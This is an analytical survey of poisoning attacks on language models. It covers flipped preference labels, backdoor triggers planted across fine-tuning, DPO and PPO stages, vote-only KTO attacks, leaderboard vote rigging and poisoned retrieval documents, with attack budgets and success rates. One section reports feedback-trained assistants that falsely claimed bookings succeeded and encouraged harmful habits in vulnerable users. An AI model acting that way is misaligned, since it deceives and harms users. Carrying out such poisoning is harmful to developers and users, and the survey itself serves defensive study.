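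After PPO on data poisoned with RankPoison, the average answer of a LLaMA-7B model grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73 percent of its answers were longer than the clean model's. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped randomly chosen pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, 57 percent of answers were longer than the clean model's. The random flips also led to more harmful answers, at 13.7 percent, against 9.9 percent for RankPoison and 7.4 percent for the clean model. When they used the word "How" as a trigger, flipping only pairs whose questions contained it, answers to such questions grew from 65 to 81 tokens, but answers to all other questions also grew, from 62 to 71.

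In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs instead of flipping the labels on existing ones, and used no trigger. They wanted a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, favourably or unfavourably. They had a language model rewrite good answers to include the name, and labelled such an answer as the winner in most of the planted pairs. They added 3,500 pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1 percent of its size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6 percent).

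Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected one, and the language model was trained on the selected answers. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset had succeeded, meaning that wanted mentions had increased and appeared in at least 10 percent of top-ranked answers. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, they appeared in at least 95 percent. A support assistant that praised Pfizer in almost every reply would soon attract attention, and the researchers call the attack over-aggressive at times.

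They also measured what each stage contributed. Every attack succeeded if the language model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3 percent of its samples after supervised fine-tuning. With one exception, success also required a reward model that preferred planted answers to the original winners at least 82.8 percent of the time. When a reward model trained on unpoisoned data chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked one with the mention until most of the answers contained it.

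### DPO compared with PPO

DPO learns from the answers in the dataset, so attackers don't have to wait for the model to generate the answer they want. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested whether this makes DPO easier to poison. They applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to the same data and trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters.

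When they chose the pairs at random, DPO was no easier to poison than PPO, and both attacks required flipping about 4 to 5 percent of the pairs. The study's best-known figure, 0.5 percent, applies to an attacker who chooses the pairs carefully. This attacker trains a DPO model on the clean data, ranks all pairs by how strongly that model prefers the winner, and flips the highest-ranked pairs. DPO takes its largest steps on votes that contradict the model's ranking, so flipping the strongest preferences has the most effect.

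On Llama 2, selecting which pairs to poison reduced the number needed about eightfold. After five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was 3.42 with 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned by selection, 3.43 with 4 percent poisoned at random, and 2.26 with 0.5 percent poisoned at random. By the scores of a clean reward model, used as a second judge, poisoning the selected 0.5 percent was somewhat less effective than poisoning a random 4 percent. On Mistral, 0.5 percent had a modest effect and 1 percent a large one, so 0.5 percent is close to the lower limit even for an attacker who can select the pairs.

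To select the pairs, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the model. Another model is a poor substitute because the most influential pairs differ between models. The top half percent for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by only 22 percent, and Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. For PPO, Rando and Tramèr had found little benefit in flipping the pairs with the widest reward gap. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that careful selection is less effective when training has two steps, first a reward model and then a language model.

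Lower values of $\beta$ and more passes over the data made DPO easier to poison. Poisoning was much harder without a trigger. The attacker had to flip about 25 percent of the pairs to make a model harmful in general, even when selecting them carefully, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical. *PoisonBench* (2024) provides a benchmark for this kind of experiment on language models, adding poisoned pairs to a clean preference dataset.

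### One trigger in two training stages

Rando and Tramèr poisoned supervised fine-tuning along with the reward model, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues, so their main results don't isolate the effect of preference data. Sanderson and colleagues varied the stages separately in June 2026, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their trigger was an everyday sentence asking for an honest answer. In the fine-tuning data, they attached it to harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. In the preference data, which again came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, they attached it to randomly chosen prompts and flipped the labels.

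The researchers tested each model on 250 harmful requests. A reply counted as a successful attack even if it only offered to help, so the attack success rate measures the model's willingness to help more than the quality of any harmful advice. They therefore also scored the replies with a clean reward model.

Poisoning 90 refusal examples, 2 percent of the total, gave an attack success rate above 90 percent right after fine-tuning. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced the rate to nearly zero in every model. A company that tested only the finished model would have concluded that its fine-tuning data were harmless.

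With DPO, flipped labels alone were enough. The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B. The record counts are calculated from the percentages and assume that training used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Flipped preference pairs | Poisoned records in all | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
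| none | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |

Twenty-two poisoned fine-tuning examples would have had no lasting effect after clean DPO. Combined with 425 flipped pairs, they did as well as 851 flipped pairs alone. Sanderson and colleagues compare budgets by adding the two percentages, which gives the second and fourth rows equal budgets, but the split attack uses about 30 percent fewer poisoned records. They also describe the last row as a larger budget that achieved less. That row contains fewer poisoned records than the fourth, so it is weak evidence against poisoning more of the fine-tuning data.

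With PPO, neither kind of poison worked alone. Flipping 5 percent of the reward model's pairs left the success rate near zero if the fine-tuning data were clean. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples as well made the attack succeed in the larger models. Qwen3 1.7B still resisted when the flipped share rose to 10 percent. (The grid of success rates for these combinations carries the label Qwen3 1.7B, which conflicts with the paper's description of that model as entirely resistant, so the label may be a mistake. A separate grid for Llama-3 8B shows the same need for both kinds of poison, measured by reward scores.)

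PPO trains on the model's own answers, which would explain this. If a model refuses every triggered request, a reward model that favours compliance has no compliant answers to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the language model produce some. Training with a clean reward model would then remove them, but a poisoned one scores them highly, so they persist. Baumgärtner and colleagues had measured the same separate roles for fine-tuning and the reward model under Best-of-N.

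The result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's footnote about clean fine-tuning data. Their models, trigger and settings were different, so both statements could be true, but their 5 percent is best read as the share needed when both stages are poisoned.

In Sanderson and colleagues' results, DPO also looks much easier to poison than PPO, even with randomly chosen pairs, while Pathmanathan and colleagues found the two about equally easy to poison. The algorithm may not be the only cause of the gap, because Sanderson and colleagues used different training setups. They trained all the weights for DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only a small set of added weights (LoRA) for PPO, with $\beta$ at 0.3. A higher $\beta$ keeps a model closer to its starting point. Neither study supports Nika and colleagues' theoretical argument that DPO becomes harder to poison than PPO when the attacker's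 target is distant.

### Why testing each stage separately can fail

Suppose the software company buys both its fine-tuning examples and its preference pairs from one vendor, and tests each purchase separately before using it. It fine-tunes a model on the vendor's examples, follows this with preference training on data it trusts, and finds that the model refuses harmful requests even with the trigger. It then takes a model fine-tuned on trusted data, runs PPO with the vendor's preference pairs, and finds that this model also refuses. Both results are correct, but a model trained on the two purchases together complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

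A more informative test would run the full sequence on all the data the company plans to use. Even that test would reveal the backdoor only if someone happened to try the trigger. The company could do better by tracing which suppliers contributed to more than one stage.

The order of the training stages also matters. Some developers run fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. In Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a clean DPO stage largely suppressed a trigger planted during fine-tuning, and PPO with a reward model trained on data with 5 percent of its labels flipped did not restore it. But a trigger planted during DPO lasted into PPO with the same poisoned reward model.

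Sanderson and colleagues present their work as a study of several attackers, but all the combined attacks described above used the same trigger in both stages. They also tested a different trigger in each stage, as attackers who were not coordinating would. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger planted during DPO lowered the average reward score from 1.14 to −5.23, while the one planted in fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers at once lowered the score about as much as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the other had almost none. The main danger is therefore one attacker with access to both stages, or several who agree on a trigger.

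### Preferring an answer without writing it

A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still seldom show it in its answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) mainly studies poisoned datasets that raise a model's benchmark scores and so tempt developers to use them. In one experiment, the researchers adapted PoisonBench's training sequence and poisoned 10 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs used for DPO. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the winning answer expressed an unsolicited negative view of AI, and the losing answer gave similar information without that view.

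| Model | Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before and after DPO | Attack success on new prompts, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's focus on relative preference. The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response's likelihood has risen relative to the rejected one's, so training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

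Before training, the hostile answer in a pair might have a log-probability of −130 and the neutral one −120. After training, the values might be −131 and −150. The model now ranks the hostile answer first, and the margin $m_\theta$ is 29. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05, yet the hostile answer is slightly less probable than before. When asked about AI, the model may write an answer that is not in the pair. Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, directly raises the probability of the answer it trains on.

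The two measurements also use different data, since the ranking figures come from the training pairs and the success rates from new prompts. Wu and colleagues don't report how the models ranked pairs they had not seen, so some of the gap could exist because the models memorised particular pairs. They ran each configuration once, so chance may account for some of the difference between Pythia and Qwen.

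Sanderson and colleagues got 100 percent from DPO with a fifth of this poison share. The difference in target behaviour probably explains much of the gap. A model that has learned to follow instructions already complies with most requests, so the flipped labels only have to extend that compliance to harmful ones. Unprompted hostility to AI was rare in Wu and colleagues' models, at 1 percent before DPO, so DPO had little to reinforce. A fixed sentence is also a more precise trigger than a subject. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the studies also differ in models and training settings.

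Because of this gap, a check on how a model ranks pairs can alert a defender to behaviour that users would rarely see. A low success rate doesn't show that the poison left the weights unchanged, since both models had reversed their ranking of nearly all the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues did not test whether further training would turn that preference into behaviour.

### Rewards checked by a rule

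GRPO with rule-checked rewards uses no preference labels that an annotator or vendor could flip, but other kinds of poisoning remain possible. Sanderson and colleagues cite experiments by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen on decentralised training, in which untrusted computers wrote some of the answers and were able to poison the model. Removing the labels also doesn't undo poison from earlier stages. DPO and PPO on clean preference data suppressed a trigger planted during fine-tuning, partly because honest preferences penalised harmful compliance, which a rule that checks sums does not do. Sanderson and colleagues did not test what GRPO does to a planted trigger.

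If a rule rewards answers that match the key in a downloaded dataset, whoever wrote the key decides what earns the reward. Wu and colleagues altered 5 percent of the answers in a multiple-choice training set so that the first option was marked correct when the option labels were slightly changed. After supervised fine-tuning, their models chose the first option in 96 to 100 percent of test questions with the changed labels. They did not try this with GRPO, but the altered key would reward the same mistake.

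### Who could edit the records

A few dishonest annotators on a small team could poison as large a share of the data as these experiments did. If the 40 or so contractors in OpenAI's 2022 project had divided the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5 percent of the preference judgments, and two dishonest ones could have poisoned 5 percent. In a workforce of thousands, many more annotators would have to collude to reach the same share.

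Access to prompts is the bigger obstacle for an annotator. Rando and Tramèr's attacker writes prompts containing the trigger and then judges the replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers both wrote prompts and judged replies, but Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually only rank replies. Giving the two jobs to different people, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, would make the attack harder. RankPoison and the 0.5 percent attack on DPO both require seeing the whole dataset, which an annotator normally can't do. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels for sabotage.

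A vendor that delivers finished data has fewer limits. It can put the same trigger in fine-tuning examples and preference pairs, and 447 bad records are easy to hide in a large delivery. The buyer may be unable to trace them. According to *PoisonBench*, model owners usually don't know the full provenance of their preference data, whether it came from people or from other companies' models. Unlike an anonymous uploader, the vendor risks its business if someone discovers the poisoning.

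An attacker needs no contract to poison public datasets, which Baumgärtner and colleagues point out developers often train on to save money. Adding pairs to an established dataset would require access to its files or help from its maintainers. It is easier to publish a new one, as long as others have a reason to download it. Wu and colleagues propose higher benchmark scores as that reason. In their DPO test, Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58.2 to 76.5 percent despite the poison. The honest pairs, which made up nine-tenths of the data, may explain the increase, since the test included no DPO run on clean data for comparison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that developers would adopt such data.

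People can also influence some datasets without access to the files. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from votes on Reddit, so people who post and vote there can influence a future edition. They would have far less control than Baumgärtner and colleagues, who wrote their pairs directly into the data. A customer who can only click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button has similarly limited control, and the success rates from these experiments don't apply to either case.

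How much poisoned data a vendor would have to supply to a large developer is uncertain. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all used the same set of about 42,500 pairs, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from the effect of their share of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr lean toward share, because two training passes over data with 3 percent poison had less effect than one pass over data with 5 percent. But a second pass only repeats the same examples, so the number of distinct poisoned pairs could still matter. For a developer with a million pairs, a 5 percent share would be 50,000 poisoned pairs, but if the number is what matters, the same attack would need only the roughly 2,100 that made up 5 percent of the smaller dataset, or 0.2 percent of the developer's data.

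## Experiments with only a user's prompts and votes

An ordinary-user attacker is a customer of the software company who can only write prompts and vote. Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether training a model on such a customer's votes changes the answers it gives to other people.

### Producing a false answer to approve

Language models will usually repeat text from a prompt on request. An attacker can therefore supply a true statement and a false one and ask the model to reply with either at random. The attacker upvotes the reply if it is the false statement and downvotes it if it is the true one. In a second version, the prompt ends with the question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt, so that training links the false answer to wording that other users might use.

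The attack works best when the false answer is neither certain nor rare. Suppose the model gives it with probability $p$ and the true answer with probability $1-p$, and let $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the false one. Approving the false answer raises $\log p$, which changes with $s$ at the rate $1-p$. Disapproving of the true answer lowers $\log(1-p)$, which pushes $s$ up at the rate $p$. When KTO training starts, both votes have the same weight by default, so the average push per prompt is proportional to

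$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. At $p=0.01$ it is 25 times smaller, because the false answer seldom appears and each disapproval of the true one changes little. At $p=0.99$ it is just as small, since approving an answer that was almost certain leaves little to raise. (Hillel and colleagues also say that the attack selects prompts where the KTO reward $r_\theta$ is near zero. But $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer when training starts, so that cannot be the advantage of a balanced prompt.)

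GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 percent of samples, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47 percent and Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, in 68 percent. The push toward the false answer is strongest at an even split, but at 68 percent it is still 87 percent of its maximum. At these rates an attacker would need roughly 300 to 470 prompts to collect 200 approvals of the false answer.

A program assembled the training records from sentences generated beforehand and assigned the votes by rule, rather than drawing on live conversations. The records are probably tidier than real logs would be, since Zephyr sometimes added other text around its choice.

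### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

Most runs used 2,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by a language model rather than by users. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO and checked the results on Qwen. They planted three kinds of behaviour: treating invented animals such as the "wag" as real, giving false financial news, and writing code that turns off the check of a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic.

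The table shows the percentage of poisoned answers from Zephyr. For the first row, the researchers wrote the questions and false answers directly into the records, as a vendor or intruder could, to measure the most Zephyr could learn through KTO.

| What the attacker planted | Poisoned / total records | Choosing between two options | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, written directly | 200 / 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
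| Invented animals, votes only | 200 / 2,000 | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before) | Almost none |
| False financial news, votes only | 200 / 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) | Almost none |
| Insecure code, votes only | 200 / 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, votes only, high volume | 5,000 / 10,000 | Not reported | 16% |

With two options, random guessing gives 50 percent. The prompt without the added question therefore removed the model's bias against the false claim about the wag but did not make the model favour it. Adding the question had a clearer effect, and the result for financial news is well above chance. The financial news test started from 34 percent, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to invent answers to vague financial questions.

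Some of the choices may reflect familiarity with sentences seen in training. Hillel and colleagues report splitting their material into training and test sets, but their configuration lists the same file of invented facts for both.

The invented animals and false news mostly failed to appear in open-ended answers, which are closer to what a customer sees. The researchers ran 45 trials with up to 5,000 records, as many as 40 percent of them poisoned, and the model kept reverting to what it had learned before. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000 reached 16 percent. Hillel and colleagues expect larger volumes to close the gap, but that expectation is based on this one run.

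KTO training on 200 directly written records produced the falsehood in 93 percent of open-ended answers, so the obstacle was the restriction to prompts and votes, not KTO. The restriction probably mattered because of copying. In the vote-only records, the false sentence is already in the prompt, so the model can get a favorable vote by learning which sentence to pick. A two-option question also includes the sentence, but an open-ended question requires the model to produce the claim unaided.

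Hillel and colleagues explain the gap differently, suggesting that votes can more easily strengthen something a model can already do than make a new claim override what it has learned. The insecure code fits both explanations. Zephyr had already learned the unsafe setting, and the attacker's prompt named only that setting, so the model had to write the surrounding program. No experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

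The two columns also come from models trained with different settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes over the data, because the model otherwise risked collapse under KTO. A lower learning rate can weaken an attack.

DPO had a much smaller effect than KTO on two-option questions. Using the same material on invented animals and 200 poisoned pairs among 2,000, Hillel and colleagues report 11 percent on two-option questions and 5 percent in open-ended answers. They describe the 11 percent as relative to the model before training, which could mean a rate or an increase. Either way, it is far below KTO's 51 and 65 percent, although they call the effects comparable. The 5 percent is slightly above KTO's result at that volume, but so small that a few misjudged answers could matter.

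On TinyMMLU, a short exam across many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2 percent before training and 62.9 percent after training on the directly written records. Scores also stayed steady after the vote-only attacks, so a developer who checked only such benchmarks would not have detected them.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Unlike the label-flipping experiments, the tests with false financial news varied both the number of poisoned records and their share of the data. With 200 poisoned records in 2,000, the success rate on two-option questions was 80.7 percent. With 100 among 10,000 clean ones, the share was about a tenth as large, but the success rate was still 73 percent. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. They suggest that clean votes on other subjects don't cancel the poison because they push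 the weights in unrelated directions.

They cite a better-known result in support. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

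Souly and colleagues found a similar result in supervised fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's public training service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But they didn't train any model on votes or preference pairs, and their attacker wrote the poisoned examples in full. The study makes Hillel and colleagues' conclusion more plausible but doesn't test it.

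The number of poisoned examples required also varies with training conditions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced it from 90 to 20. Timing and later training mattered too. Adding 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour afterwards greatly weakened the German backdoor.

In these experiments, almost nothing in the clean data contradicted the poison. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so no clean example shows the model a different way to respond to it. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they also included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned no matter how much harmless data they added. Similarly, no honest users vote on answers about the wag, and few records in a general dataset like UltraFeedback are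 likely to concern the financial headlines.

Refunds are different because honest customers ask about them and vote on the answers. The experiments suggest that clean votes on other subjects offer little protection, but don't show how much honest votes on the same question would help. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned records at 100 and vary the number of those honest votes.

For general damage to a model, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, approximately followed

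$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the attacker's contribution stays fixed while the dataset grows, $\varepsilon$ falls and so does the damage. Someone who wants to make an assistant worse at everything would have to keep pace with its honest data, while someone with a narrow target might not.

Clean data can strengthen the effect of a fixed amount of poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, and every prompt included the name Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, requested with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72 percent of the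 time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

In a second test, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists. The effect peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and vanished when all of them were. They argue that a model trained only on poisoned lists cannot tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers, and that clean lists show it that the German goes with the name. A company that tested a suspicious batch without clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless. The number of poisoned examples also matters. In a related experiment on old bird names, cutting them from 600 to 100 nearly removed the effect.

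These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the same mechanism might hinder an attacker who can only vote. Honest conversations about refunds don't include the attacker's instruction to choose between two statements at random, so training on them could teach the model to make the false claim only when given that instruction, which no other customer would type. No one has tested this on votes.

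### Steps missing from the experiment

Hillel and colleagues used no reward model, so the false votes acted on the language model directly. PPO would have little to reinforce in a model that rarely mentions the wag's supposed habits when asked about the animal. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson and colleagues found that flipped preference labels alone hardly affected models trained with PPO. The vote-only attack would probably be weaker under PPO than under KTO, but this is an inference from experiments with a different kind of poison.

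The experiment also did not filter votes. A prompt that supplies two statements and asks for one at random does not look like a normal support question, and 200 of them on one subject would stand out. If the company limits how many votes each account can contribute, the attacker also needs more accounts. One simple filter would discard votes on answers that only repeat a sentence from the prompt. It would remove the votes about the wag, along with votes on some honest requests for quotations, but it would miss the votes for insecure code. An attacker could look for less obvious prompts, and it is unknown how much of the effect would remain.

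The trained models had only about 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 was tested only on whether a prompt could produce the false answer, so its 43 percent does not measure how it would respond to training. A larger model's knowledge might be harder to overturn. It might also learn more from a few examples, and Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. Commercial systems may also have other safeguards, as Hillel and colleagues acknowledge.

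### Harm from votes without an attacker

A company that retrains repeatedly on users' votes creates a loop, because each new model writes the answers for the next round of voting. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated such a loop with no attacker. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users played by language models, which approved or disapproved of its replies. The researchers trained the model with KTO on the clearest approvals and disapprovals, then repeated the process with the new model.

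In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to disapprove when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to provide it. The starting model had behaved well in nearly all cases, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

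With repeated rounds of votes, a false answer doesn't have to be as common at the start. Once one round has made a rare answer somewhat more likely, users see more examples they can approve in the next. An attacker could exploit this too, although Williams and colleagues didn't test that.

In a later experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy setting were vulnerable. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Votes from the other 98 percent didn't prevent this because they concerned conversations with a different kind of user. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person. However, the vulnerable users were easy to recognise in the simulation because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

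Two countermeasures had limited effect. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly while improving the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed little change.

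The votes in these experiments came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that simulated users do not represent real ones in every setting. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that a related problem can occur in real products.

### False votes on a public leaderboard

Researchers have also studied vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine how the models rank but do not in themselves train them, so the studies examine how easily false votes can get in among many real ones and change the ranking.

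*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that altering the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes could be enough to raise a model's position. Both papers used offline simulations and did not alter the real ranking. The second used about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models, and 500 votes would be 0.03 percent of that total.

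Such a small share of votes can work because an attacker only has to overtake the next model, which may have almost the same score. In the vote-rigging study, the best strategies also used contests in which the promoted model did not appear, since the ranking compares all the models and votes against a rival can help. Planting a false refund claim through votes is harder, because the effect of training on those votes must carry over to the model's answers to a plain question.

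The first study's researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on countermeasures, including a login requirement and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. By their analysis, the full set of measures substantially raises the cost of an attack. The vote-rigging study's researchers tested several defences of their own and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Logins and reCAPTCHA make fake accounts and automated voting more expensive, but they cannot stop real people from selling their votes.

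## Experiments that plant documents in a retrieval corpus

A customer who plants a page in a software company's help wiki needs it to rank among the top $k$ results for the target question and then to influence the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Researchers have compared many later attacks with the one in that paper.

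The two conditions can conflict. A page containing only the question would match it almost perfectly but contain no answer. A persuasive paragraph about year-long refunds might lead the model to repeat the false claim but rank below the company's own refund policy. Zou and colleagues therefore build each document from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining two texts. $I$ carries the false claim, and $S$ gets the document retrieved.

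### A document in two parts

To produce $I$, the attacker gives a language model the question and the false answer and asks for a short supporting passage, of about 30 words in the main experiments. The attacker then has the model answer the question with only this passage as context, and asks for a new passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. With GPT-4, this took fewer than three queries per passage on average. The attacker doesn't use the target system's model, and assumes that a passage that produces the false answer on its own will also produce it when a different model sees it alongside other passages.

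How the attacker writes $S$ depends on what is known about the retriever. An attacker who knows nothing about it copies the question, since no text resembles a question more than the question itself. If the developer uses a public retriever, the attacker can download it and search for the text that scores highest for the question $x$:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{score}(x,\, S'\oplus I)$$

The search starts from the copied question and replaces word fragments, using the retriever's gradients to find replacements that raise the score.

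Knowing the retriever made little difference to the attack. On one dataset, planted texts filled 96 percent of the top five places when the attacker did not know the retriever and all of them when the attacker did, but the attack success rate was 97 percent in both cases. On another dataset, texts optimised for the retriever did slightly worse, perhaps because the replacements used to optimise them had damaged their meaning. Keeping the retriever secret is therefore a weak protection against an attacker who knows the question.

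### Five places in the ranking

Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering datasets, Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia texts) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web texts). They picked 100 questions from each, had GPT-4 invent a false answer to every question, and planted five texts per question. The retriever, Contriever, returned five passages. Across eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the version of the attack with copied questions succeeded on 88 to 99 percent of questions. The rate given in the study's summary is 90 percent. The success rate was still 94 to 100 percent in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the size of the one Lewis and colleagues had used.

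To see why such a large corpus offers little protection, suppose someone asks the support assistant whether a refund is possible after six months. The table shows what the retriever might return; the similarity scores are invented.

| Place | Before planting | After planting one page | After planting five pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund policy, with the 30-day limit (0.82) | Planted page (0.93) | Planted page (0.93) |
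| 2 | How to request a refund (0.78) | Refund policy (0.82) | Planted page (0.92) |
| 3 | Replacing a damaged product (0.74) | How to request a refund (0.78) | Planted page (0.92) |
| 4 | Changing a payment method (0.69) | Replacing a damaged product (0.74) | Planted page (0.91) |
| 5 | Cancelling a subscription (0.66) | Changing a payment method (0.69) | Planted page (0.90) |

In the last column, the refund policy is still in the wiki, but the model never receives it. This column corresponds to Zou and colleagues' main result, in which they planted five texts and the retriever returned five passages, nearly all of them planted. The 97 percent success rate shows that models answer from their context when nothing in it conflicts, but it is poor evidence of what happens when true and false passages appear together. When the researchers let the retriever return more than five passages, the results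 included more genuine passages and the success rate fell.

They also planted each part of the document alone, with PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Both parts | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, the false passages took 99 percent of the top search results even without a copy of the question, so an attacker could leave out the copy, which is the feature a filter would find most easily. On the other two datasets, the false passages without the copied question took fewer than half of the top results but still changed more than half of the answers.

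Systems with extra checks did only somewhat better. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess whether retrieved passages are relevant, gave the false answer on 73 to 87 percent of questions. Planted passages are written to be relevant, so checking relevance gives no grounds for rejecting them. An agent that wrote its own search queries and could search several times before answering gave the false answer on 52 to 72 percent.

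### One document among honest ones

An editor might notice five new wiki pages about the same refund question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker only one text per question. To estimate how many retrieved passages would compete with that text, they first had GPT-4o-mini count, for 50 questions from Natural Questions, how many of the top five passages supported the right answer. The count was below three for most questions and four for only a few. The second column of the refund table shows a typical case, in which four genuine pages remain but only one mentions the time limit.

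A single PoisonedRAG text therefore did fairly well, with success rates of 52 to 83 percent on four OpenAI models and the same three datasets. The new attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84 to 98 percent. It keeps the copied question but replaces the rest with text that mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. The text thus supplies a reason to disregard passages that give the correct answer. On the refund wiki, such a page would describe the 30-day limit as the old policy. Because companies do change their policies, the wording alone would not expose the claim as false.

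CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which anyone can get by asking the assistant first. In a second version, a language model rewrites the claims as a smoother passage, so that the falsehood might also affect answers to related questions. Both versions had similar success rates, which stayed about the same when the retriever kept 30 passages instead of five. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, had become less successful as the retriever returned more unpoisoned passages.

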